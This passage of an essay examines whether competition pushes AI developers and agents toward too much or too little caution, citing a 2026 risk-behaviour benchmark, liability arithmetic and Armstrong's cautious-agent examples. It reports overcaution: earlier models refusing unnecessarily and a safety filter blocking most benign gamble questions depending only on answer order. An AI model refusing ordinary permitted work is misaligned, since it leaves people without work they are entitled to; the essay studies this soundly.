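Developers have responded to such complaints before. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused unnecessarily and advertised the new models as less likely to do so.

However, newer models do not always refuse less. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a certain amount and a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 answered all of nearly 36,000 such questions, but a safety filter on the later Opus 5.5 blocked so many that the researchers left that model out of their main analysis. In one scenario, the filter blocked 89% of the questions when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain amount came first.

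Commercial pressure could be weaker against overly cautious actions than against refusals, because users notice a refusal immediately but may never notice that a care-home assistant chose a token gesture over a better schedule. A rival would first have to show them that a better schedule was possible.

### What would narrow the gap?

Customers may prefer caution when the stakes are high. Mikaelson and colleagues found that four leading models became more averse to risk as the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 would give up about 5% of that value to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. In a scenario where it managed a teachers' pension fund, it chose a certain 6% annual return over an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly averse to risk in this scenario, though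 close to neutral in most others. Competition has therefore not removed caution from these products, at least when the goal is clear and only the outcome is uncertain.

Legal liability could make recklessness less profitable. Suppose each extra point of reported happiness earns a care home $1,000 a year, so the home that drugs its residents earns $8,000 more than the one with the new schedule. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone discovers the drugs, damages of more than $160,000 would make them unprofitable on average. But if the owner has only $50,000 and no insurance, damages above that amount add no deterrent because the owner can't pay them.

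Rules that apply to every developer would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by being less cautious. But a rule that fixed the temperature T would be easy to evade, because a developer could make an agent bolder by shrinking all its scores. Regulators would do better to test what agents do, or to prohibit particular actions. Even then, a developer outside the rules could take influence from those bound by them.

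The gap is also smaller when a single plan can do well under all the candidates. In Armstrong's example of a robot that can settle on a compromise square, both an average-maximising agent and one that uses the hard minimum can choose that square, so the cautious agent gives up no reward. In another version, the best squares each score 1.5 under one candidate and −0.1 under the other. A robot that applies the hard minimum to each turn avoids them, but one that applies it to its whole plan can divide its time between them and average about 0.7 under both, apart from the turns it spends travelling.

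Armstrong points out that sharing limited resources can still benefit everyone, as it does in most of the economy. When some candidates directly oppose each other, an agent can refer the conflict to a mentor, and it loses little if such conflicts are rare. This works less well for unfamiliar projects, where the candidates are likely to disagree more often and the mentor may not know the answer either. A less cautious rival may also have the most to gain from those projects.
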